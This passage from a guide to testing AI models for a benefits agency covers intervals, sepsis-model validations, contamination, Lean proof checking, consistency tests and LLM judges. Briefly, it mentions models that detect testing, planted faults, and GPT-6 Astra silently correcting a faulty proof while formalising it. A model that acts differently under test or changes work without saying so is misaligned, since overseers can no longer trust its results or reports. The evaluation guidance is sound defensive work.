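Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases behind it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For sensitivity, p is 0.8 and n is 100, so the interval is (0.8192 ± 0.0807) ÷ 1.0384, or 71.1% to 86.7%. The vendor's figures for sensitivity (90%) and specificity both lie above the corresponding intervals, so bad luck in the sample is unlikely to explain the gap. The sensitivity interval implies that the model could plausibly miss about 670 to 1,440 ineligible claims a year.

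Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model makes no errors in 50 cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

The interval for sensitivity depends on how many ineligible claims are in the sample. Most of the officers' work therefore goes on claims that don't narrow it:

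| Random claims read | Ineligible claims among them | Interval if the model flags 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 50 | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 75.8% to 83.6% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 77.4% to 82.4% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many claims.

A small test also makes a pass mark unreliable. If the pass mark is 85 out of 100 ineligible claims, a model that finds only 80% in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing. The agency could instead require the bottom of the interval to reach 85%, which takes 92 out of 100. But then a model that finds 90% in the long run would fail about two times in three. With 400 ineligible claims, the 80% model has less than a 1% chance of reaching the 85% mark. The agency should work out these chances before it draws the sample, while it can still make the sample bigger.

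Results for subgroups are often imprecise because they rest on few cases. Suppose 10 of the 100 ineligible claims come from people with no fixed address, and the model flags 6 of them. The interval runs from 31% to 83%, so the model could be flagging ineligible claims from this group about as often as those from everyone else, or it could be missing two-thirds of them. The remedy is to draw more claims at random from that group until the sample includes perhaps 100 ineligible ones.

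The agency then has to weight the results by each group's share of ineligible claims. Suppose the model flags 60 of those 100 and 74 of the 90 ineligible claims from everyone else. People with no fixed address make up only a tenth of ineligible claims, so the correct overall rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 82.2%, or 80%. Adding the counts without weighting them would give 134 out of 190, or 71%.

### What it costs to prove a very low error rate

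Suppose the vendor says its model never wrongly flags a terminally ill claimant. The agency runs 300 claims from terminally ill people through the model and finds no wrong flags. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With no errors in n cases, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 claims, the limit is about 1%.

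Much lower limits get expensive. If an officer needs two hours to establish the right answer for one file:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Officer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 hours |

At 1,700 working hours a year, 6,000 hours is about three and a half years of one officer's time, and 60,000 hours is 35 years. One error among the 3,000 cases would raise the number of cases needed to about 4,750. Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the agency allows, would make no errors in 3,000 cases only 22% of the time.

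A deployer told that a model is "99.99% accurate" should ask how many cases the vendor tested. For most deployers, limiting the harm from a rare error is cheaper than proving that the error almost never happens. For instance, a person could review every flag on a terminally ill claimant.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a vendor's accuracy figure failing a local test comes from US hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and kills many hospital patients. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which scored every patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high.

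In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts on 6,971 stays, about 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. The hospital's cut-off for alerts was within the range Epic suggested, according to the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare.

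Doctors had already given many of the flagged patients antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received timely antibiotics. A deployer should separately count the flagged cases that staff would have missed, because a flag adds little if the caseworker would have opened the file anyway.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep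 Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. A vendor can therefore report a correct accuracy figure for an outcome other than the one the buyer cares about.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. At each one they set the cut-off so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

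| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if those count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

(The bottom row is calculated from the figures above it.) The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores that early, so excluding these patients is a fair way to judge the model. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will trigger an alert in time has to include them.

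This time the vendor's range, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right. The new version also beat the old one at all four health systems, where the old one's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. A hospital still couldn't have predicted its own result from the average. Catching 60% of the cases at Michigan took a cut-off of 14, so Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer. These differences remained even though each health system had tuned the model on its own patients, and how an untuned copy would have done there is unknown.

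According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How many hospitals test locally

More hospitals now test their models than when Epic's first version spread. ONC, the US government's health technology office, analysed a 2024 survey of hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% said they had evaluated all or most of them, up from 63% a year earlier. For bias, 74% said they had evaluated at least some models, and 57% all or most. Another 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated accuracy. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) write in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that the survey asked specifically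 about evaluations on the hospital's or health system's own data.

These figures probably make hospitals look a little better than they are. About half of hospitals replied, they were describing their own conduct, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a blind test on thousands of patients to a few hours' work in a spreadsheet. Local testing matters to most hospitals because few rely only on models they built. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and that 74% of those had models from the company that supplies their patient records software.

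### Contamination

Contamination can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the vendor once worked for the agency and trained its model on old claims that include 40 of the 100 ineligible claims in the test. The model flags 95% of those 40 and 80% of the other 60:

40 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.80 = 38 + 48 = 86

The measured sensitivity is 86%, so the model passes the 85% mark, although it will find only 80% of new ineligible claims.

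The best protection is to test on claims that arrived after the vendor finished training. The agency can also compare the model's accuracy on older and newer claims. A sharp drop on the newer ones suggests contamination, though a change in the law between the two periods could also cause this. If the agency trains its own model, it should divide its records by claimant rather than by claim. Otherwise, someone who renews every year could appear in both the training data and the test, and the model might match her to her earlier records.

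An agency can also gradually contaminate its own test. If it reruns the same 1,000 claims after every vendor adjustment and tells the vendor each result, the vendor will end up with a model fitted to those claims. The agency can prevent this by keeping a few hundred claims sealed for the final decision.

Public tests of language models are much more exposed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real software projects that developers long used to compare models. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026, covered in The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

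### Errors in the ground truth

OpenAI's audit also found faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified, which marks a solution by running test code on it. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them the test code rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

Officers make mistakes too, and when ineligible claims are rare, a few mistakes distort the result badly. Suppose officers get 5% of claims wrong, marking 45 of 900 eligible claims as ineligible and clearing 5 of 100 ineligible ones. They have then labelled 140 claims "ineligible", and a perfect model would flag only 95 of them. Its measured sensitivity would be 68%, while a worse model that copied the officers' mistakes would score 100%.

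Two officers should therefore read each file separately, and a third should settle disagreements. If their mistakes are independent, this cuts wrong labels from 5% to about 0.7%, and the perfect model's measured sensitivity rises to about 94%. This method takes a little over twice as many readings. Officers who trained together tend to share mistakes, so the real improvement will be smaller.

The agency should reread the claims on which the officers and the model disagreed, together with a random share of those on which they agreed. Rereading only the disagreements would save time, but it could only raise the model's measured accuracy, because nobody would check the claims that both got wrong. OpenAI's audit has a similar limit, since it started from problems that models failed and so can't measure how often the benchmark accepts wrong solutions.

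Sometimes nobody has made a mistake and the definition alone changes the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same outputs against three established definitions:

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
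| --- | --- | --- |
| Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Medicare quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The definition with the highest AUC did not give the most reliable alerts. At the cut-offs the study used to balance the two kinds of error, 11.4% of alerts were right under the research definition and 6.8% under the Medicare one, largely because fewer patients meet the Medicare definition. A benefits agency similarly has to choose whether "ineligible" means any overpayment or only claims that an officer would stop, and the test should use the meaning that matches the decision.

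Dutta and colleagues also checked the database queries that applied these definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records. The check was sensible, but the sample was small. By the rule of three, even finding no errors in 35 records would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 9%.

### One model, very different scores

The way a tester runs a model and counts its successes can affect the score as much as the model itself. On September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They come from two different harnesses, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% is from a standard harness that treats every developer's model alike, while the 99.9% is from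 one that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information Astra works with. The lower figure is better for comparing models, and the higher one may be a better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's features, so a customer needs to know which harness produced a score.

The agency's set-up includes the cut-off score, the built-in instructions, and the software that reads scanned forms. If the vendor tested on neatly typed data but half the agency's claims arrive as photographs of paper, the agency should test on the photographs.

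How the tester counts also matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, scored the second Epic model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays:

| | One result per stay | One result per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score used | The highest in the 8 hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay if it never did | The highest in the past 2 hours |
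| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Counting by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the tester chooses each sepsis patient's score knowing when the sepsis began and ignores false alerts earlier in the stay. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse answering alerts would experience. When the team simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues accept that the hourly results depend on the time windows they chose, and they tested an untuned copy of the model in one hospital group. The agency would also have to decide how to count if its model rescored a claim every time a new document arrived.

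Easy cases raise scores as well. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of encounters were emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and very few had sepsis. The overall AUC under the research definition was 0.89, but among patients admitted through the emergency department it was 0.75. If the sample is full of simple renewals that no officer would question, the agency should report accuracy on the harder claims separately.

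### Outcomes known only for flagged claims

Once a model is in use, it affects which cases people investigate. Caseworkers open the 10,750 flagged claims and find 4,000 ineligible ones. Nobody opens the other 39,250, so the 1,000 ineligible claims among them go into the records as eligible. An analyst who later tests the model against those records will find that it flagged every known ineligible claim, a sensitivity of 100%. If the vendor then retrains the model on the same records, the new version will learn that claims like the 1,000 missed ones are eligible.

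A random sample of unflagged claims fixes this. Suppose officers read 400 of them in full and find 10 ineligible (2.5%). The interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.5%, so the model missed roughly 540 to 1,780 ineligible claims that year. Together with the 4,000 that caseworkers found, this puts sensitivity between 69% and 88%, which is a wide range but much better than a false 100%.

The sepsis studies have a version of this problem that no sample of old records can fix. Wong and colleagues' 2026 definition counts only patients whose doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so it classifies an untreated patient with sepsis as not having it. A false alert might also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which could make the alert appear correct. The team found that sepsis rates hadn't changed noticeably after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less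 likely.

Running a model silently avoids the second difficulty. At Mass General Brigham and in the Tuttle study, the model scored patients as they came in, but clinicians didn't see the scores and so couldn't react to them. M-25-21, from the Executive Office of the President, encourages US agencies to test the AI they buy in real-world conditions, and a silent run does this at no risk to claimants. The benefits agency could have the model score every new claim for three months, about 12,500 claims, while caseworkers carry on as before. Officers would then read a random sample of those claims in full, without seeing the scores.

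### Faults that a good test can miss

A random sample contains few rare cases. If one claim in 5,000 has an unusual combination of facts that the model handles badly, a random sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing no such claim. The agency can write extra test cases for combinations that worry its officers, though these won't cover combinations nobody thought of. It can report the results separately from the random sample so that they don't distort the percentages.

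Testing also can't rule out a deliberately planted fault. Some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so their test results may not carry over to ordinary work. Even without either problem, a pass applies only to the version, set-up and kinds of claim tested, and the agency will have to test again as those change.

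## Checking outputs when the right answer is not known

Every test in the previous section needs someone who can work out the right answer. Sometimes nobody can, or not soon enough:

- The answer arrives late. A tribunal may take nine months to rule on an appeal, and the benefits agency can't wait that long to find out whether its flagging model works.
- Experts disagree. Two experienced officers can read the same file and differ on whether a couple live together.
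- The output is free text. Two good summaries of one file may hardly share a sentence.
- The task is too hard for the people checking it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) makes this point about research-level mathematics, where it is hard to establish that a proof is correct without expert review.

Outputs are easiest to check when the right answer is only delayed. The agency can store each output with the model version that produced it, and score it once the tribunal has ruled. Only some claimants appeal, so the scored cases aren't a random sample. Until the tribunal rules, and in the other three situations, the agency needs different evidence. The methods below start with those that depend least on human judgement.

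### Outputs that carry their own check

Some outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one without knowing how the solver did it.

Mathematical proofs in Lean are the strictest example. Lean is a programming language in which a theorem is a precise statement and a proof is a series of steps. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody needs to understand or trust the model that produced it.

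On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted roughly 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 groups of results, so outsiders know very little about how it found most of its proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing OpenAI's own notes, reports that roughly 42% of the main results have Lean versions. Anyone can run the Lean checker on those, so it hardly matters how the model found them.

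The rest need human readers to catch errors like those found in the first few days. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

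Some evidence from elsewhere supports his worry. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The paper promotes the tool, but experts confirmed the mistakes. They also found that the main conclusions still held after revision, so a result can be true even if its original proof is flawed.

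### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose the agency wants proof that its payment software never underpays anyone, and a programmer proves that it never pays a negative amount. Lean would accept the proof, but the software could still underpay claimants.

One of OpenAI's manuscripts requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but its Lean version leaves out the requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, as *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out. *MechAlign* (2026) inspected 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects and identified possible mismatches for further review, but these findings are not enough to calculate an error rate.

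*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives a better idea of how often such mistakes occur. The researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations, then had language models search for mistakes and checked what the models found. Eleven of the 50 translations were wrong. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The researchers were careful and worked only on statements, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a formal statement is right because a specialist wrote it.

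Checking a statement is still much less work than checking a proof. *LeanReviewBench* describes a tool that traced 227 definitions and results that the main theorem of a Brownian motion project depends on, and selected 14 for a person to review. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a system that also uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches the paper's. Ordinary software determines whether the statement has been proved, so the model can misjudge the match but can't make an unproved result count as proved.

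The written proof may also differ from the one Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put the proof into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factorisation without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who took this as a check of the original proof would have wrongly concluded that the proof was correct.

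Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but reusing a step from the paper requires checking that step.

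Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result applies to a program that must handle every possible text, so it doesn't rule out a mathematician checking one statement.

### Programs and quotations

Few deployers need models to prove theorems, but many use them to write code or answer questions from documents, and both kinds of output can be partly checked.

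| Output | Automatic check | What a person still has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof in Lean | The kernel checks every step | Whether the formal statement means what the user wants |
| Program | Software runs it on cases with known results | Inputs that no test covers; whether the tests themselves are right |
| Quotation | Software looks for the exact words on the cited page | Whether the quotation is fair and the document is still valid; what the output leaves out |

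If a language model writes a program that calculates benefit payments, the agency can test the program on 500 claims that officers have already calculated by hand. The tests should include amounts just above and below every limit in the rules, where programs often go wrong. A program that passes can still miscalculate other claims.

The agency can require the summariser to support each statement with a quotation and a page number. A short program can then search the page for those words. It will flag every invented quotation, and some real ones if the scan is poor. But the agency may have since withdrawn the quoted letter. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for bank risk managers, warns that a faithfully cited answer can reproduce a wrong source. It treats omissions as a separate kind of failure, which no check on quotations can detect.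 The agency can catch some omissions by having software list every document in the file and mark those the summary never cites, which gives a caseworker a short list to check.

### Consistency tests

Even when an agency doesn't know the right answer, it may be able to tell that two outputs can't both be right. Software engineers check for this with metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, or that should move it in a known direction, and count how often the output doesn't respond as expected.

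Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in the outputs of models that may be better at a task than the people checking them. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over the years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record. A checker can see that these outputs are faulty without knowing the best chess move or the right bail decision.

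The benefits agency could run three tests of this kind on 2,000 recent claims, 800 of them from couples. The results here are invented:

| Change to the claim | What should happen | Claims | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the same income as a weekly amount instead of a yearly one | The flag stays the same | 2,000 | 14 (0.7%) |
| Swap the two adults on a couple's form, where the law treats them alike | The flag stays the same | 800 | 72 (9%) |
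| Raise savings in five steps, from half the legal limit to twice the limit | The score never falls | 2,000 | 110 (5.5%) |

The second test gives the agency a minimum error rate without any officer deciding a claim. Each couple is either eligible or ineligible, so if swapping the adults changes the flag, one of the two outputs is wrong. The 72 violations therefore mean at least 72 wrong outputs out of 1,600, or 4.5%. The true rate could be much higher, since the model may also give the same wrong output for both orders.

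A violation of the third test gives the analyst something to investigate, such as whether the training data contained few people with savings just over the limit. It doesn't prove that any flag is wrong, because a score can fall slightly and stay above the cut-off.

A test like the third could have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network without anyone reading its weights. The team could have added asthma to each patient's record and counted how often the predicted risk fell, but only if someone had thought to test asthma. The expected direction of the change also has to come from the law or from arithmetic. If an analyst just assumes that frequent movers are more likely to be ineligible, the test will favor a model that reproduces her prejudice.

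Passing these tests doesn't show that a model is correct. A model that flags nobody passes the first two, and it also passes the third if it gives everyone the same score. So does a model that flags all renters and nobody else. The tests can run on thousands of claims overnight and are good at finding faults, but the agency should never report "98% consistent" as if it meant "98% accurate".

Language models need an extra step because they can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the agency adds an irrelevant leaflet to 200 files, and 9% of the new summaries omit the letter that decides the case. It should also rerun the summariser on the original files. If 4% of those summaries omit the letter too, the leaflet accounts for only about five of the nine percentage points.

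### A second model or a panel of experts

A second model can give an opinion on all 50,000 claims, which officers don't have time to do. If the two models disagree about a flag, one of them is wrong, and officers can look at those claims first. It is harder to know what to make of agreement. Suppose each model is wrong on 15% of claims:

| | Errors are independent | Half of each model's errors are on claims the other also gets wrong |
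| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 72.25% | 77.5% |
| One wrong | 25.5% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 2.25% | 7.5% |
| Share wrong when they agree | 3.0% | 8.8% |

When the models share errors, they agree on 85% of claims instead of 74.5%, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their answer is correct. If a vendor advertises that two models often agree, the reason may be that they make the same mistakes.

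Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models, including 349 on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Buying from two vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that their models will make different errors, because both vendors may have built on the same base model or trained on much the same text.

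Polling more models doesn't reliably identify the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

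Something similar happened with a proof that the mathematician Q. Tang wrote with AI help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a major error in the proof and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, which like GPT-6 Pro come from OpenAI, then found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error, which broke the proof. Although this is a single case from a paper that promotes OSVerify, it is a good reason not to count three reviews by related models as three independent opinions.

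The agency can use the 1,000 claims its officers have already decided to measure how often two claim-flagging models fail on the same claims, which none of these figures measures. The vendor's model got 155 of those claims wrong. If a second model also gets 155 wrong, and its errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 24 of the same claims. If both are wrong on 90, the second model adds little as a check.

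A good comparison model should differ from the model being checked in its training data, labels and method. A points score that the agency's analysts fit to randomly chosen, fully investigated claims would be a better check on the vendor's network than another network trained on old fraud referrals, even if the points score were somewhat less accurate.

Experts can fill the same role if there are fewer cases. For questions on which officers disagree, such as whether a couple live together, the agency could give 200 files to three officers separately and record how often any two of them agree. If that is 80% of the time, a model that agrees with each officer about 80% of the time is doing roughly as well as another officer would by that measure, and one that agrees with them 65% of the time is doing worse. The agency should keep all three opinions, because a majority vote would hide how uncertain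 the answers are.

### A language model as judge

None of these methods measures what share of the summariser's output is good enough. Officers could read a sample and count the good summaries, but each file takes a long time to review. Developers often use a second language model as a judge instead. It reads the file and the summary, and passes or fails the summary against written criteria.

The agency might count a summary as acceptable if it mentions every document that could change the decision, states nothing the file doesn't support, and gives the right date for each event. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 summaries and passes 8,400, or 84%. The agency can't report that 84% are acceptable until it knows how often the judge is wrong.

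To find out, officers read a random 250 of the 10,000 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. They accept 200 and reject 50. The judge passed 190 of the 200 acceptable summaries (95%) but failed only 30 of the 50 unacceptable ones (60%), so it passes two in five bad summaries.

The raw pass rate mixes correct passes with mistaken ones:

raw pass rate = a × true share + (1 − u) × (1 − true share)

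Here a is the share of acceptable summaries that the judge passes, and u is the share of unacceptable ones that it fails. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (raw pass rate + u − 1) ÷ (a + u − 1)

= (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 ÷ 0.55 = 80%

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the 10,000 summaries, it implies:

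| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Unacceptable | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| All | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which 800 of the passed summaries are bad, so a caseworker shouldn't treat a pass as proof that a particular summary is safe to use.

The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the 60% comes from only 50 summaries and has a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. The corrected share is about 73% if the judge fails 46% of bad summaries, and about 84% if it fails 72%. The uncertainty grows with a weaker judge, because a + u − 1 gets closer to zero. At zero, the judge passes good and bad summaries equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about quality.

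### When the judge's error rates change

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the summaries it scores as on those the officers read. This assumption is reasonable if the officers read a random sample from the same batch, but reusing last year's error rates is much riskier.

Suppose the vendor updates the summariser and the share of acceptable summaries stays at 80%, but the new version writes so fluently that its omissions are harder to spot. The judge still passes 95% of acceptable summaries, but it now fails only 40% of unacceptable ones, so the raw pass rate rises to 88%. Correcting that rate with the judge's old error rates gives 87%. The agency would report an improvement of seven points even though the summaries were no better.

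Informa Connect recommends validating the judge as a model in its own right, with defined criteria, comparison against expert review, and checks after any change. It adds that a judge may fail in the same ways as the model it is judging. The agency should therefore avoid a judge built on the same base model as its summariser. It should also have officers read a fresh sample whenever either model changes or a new kind of file arrives.

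### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have a more general method for combining a few human labels with many machine ones, which they call prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average on the summaries nobody has read, and adds the average gap between officers and judge on those that officers have read:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unread summaries + (officers' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the summaries officers read)

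The judge passed 8,190 (84%) of the 9,750 summaries that officers didn't read. Of the 250 they did read, officers accepted 200 (80%) and the judge passed 210 (84%). The estimated acceptance rate is 84% + (80% − 84%), or 80%.

The two methods agree here, but they have different uses. The earlier formula works only for pass-or-fail verdicts, and can use labels from another batch if the error rates carry over. Prediction-powered inference also works for numbers, such as the average count of missing letters per summary. It doesn't need the judge's error rates at all, but it does need officers to read a random sample of the batch in question. If they do, a bad judge can't systematically push the estimate up or down. It can only widen the margin of error:

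margin = 1.96 × √( variance of judge's verdicts ÷ N + variance of the gap ÷ n )

N is the number of unread summaries, n is the number that officers read, and the gap is the officers' verdict minus the judge's on each summary, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. With 9,750 unread summaries and 250 read ones:

| Method | Margin | Officer readings needed for the same margin without a judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
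| Officers alone | ±5.0 points | 250 |
| With the agency's judge (95% and 60%) | ±4.3 points | About 330 |
| With a better judge (98% and 95%) | ±2.2 points | About 1,330 |

After 10,000 verdicts, the agency's judge has saved its officers about 80 readings, which may not justify setting it up. The better judge saves more than 1,000, so it is worth taking some time to improve the judge's instructions before running it on everything. An agency that changes the instructions should test the new ones on summaries outside the 250, for the same reason that it keeps some claims sealed when testing the flagging model.

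### Reporting a judge's score

As an example of a score that someone else can challenge, Informa Connect gives a mean of 0.88 for faithfulness to the source, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across twenty runs on a named set of cases, against a threshold of 0.85. This is far better than "faithfulness was 0.9". But repeating the runs measures only how much the score varies. If the agency's judge scored the summaries twenty times and passed about 84% each time, the score would look stable but still be four points too high.

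The agency should therefore report the raw and corrected rates together, with the interval, the number of summaries that officers read, the judge's two error rates, and the versions of both models. Someone who sees only the 84% cannot know that the judge passes 40% of bad summaries.

An average can also hide the most serious failures. Informa Connect describes twenty generated reports, of which nineteen read well and one omits a required party. A wrong date in a letter that nobody needs counts as a failure too, but it won't cause anyone to lose their benefits. When officers reject a summary, they should therefore record whether its fault would have led a caseworker to the wrong decision. If that is true of 10 of the 50 they reject, about 4% of all summaries are dangerous, or about 400 in the batch of 10,000.

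## Choosing which outputs a person must review

The benefits agency can learn from sampling that about 4% of its summaries are dangerous, but not which ones. Checking all 50,000 claims at 30 minutes each would take 25,000 hours a year, or nearly 15 full-time officers, so the agency has to choose which outputs to review. It should first decide which ones always need review, then use the model's confidence to sort the rest.

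### Outputs that need review at any confidence

A person should check an output before anyone acts on it if any of these is true:

- **A wrong output would harm someone.** At the agency, this covers every flag that could stop, cut or delay a payment.
- **The effect is hard to reverse.** An example is closing a claim when the deadline for a new one has passed.
- **The case falls outside the tested use.** It may involve a new benefit, a form in a language that the test didn't include, or a model version that nobody has tested.

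These reviews are necessary even when the model's confidence is high, because a model learns its confidence from the same data that causes its errors. If the pneumonia network had learned the asthma pattern, it would have predicted with high confidence that asthmatics could safely go home.

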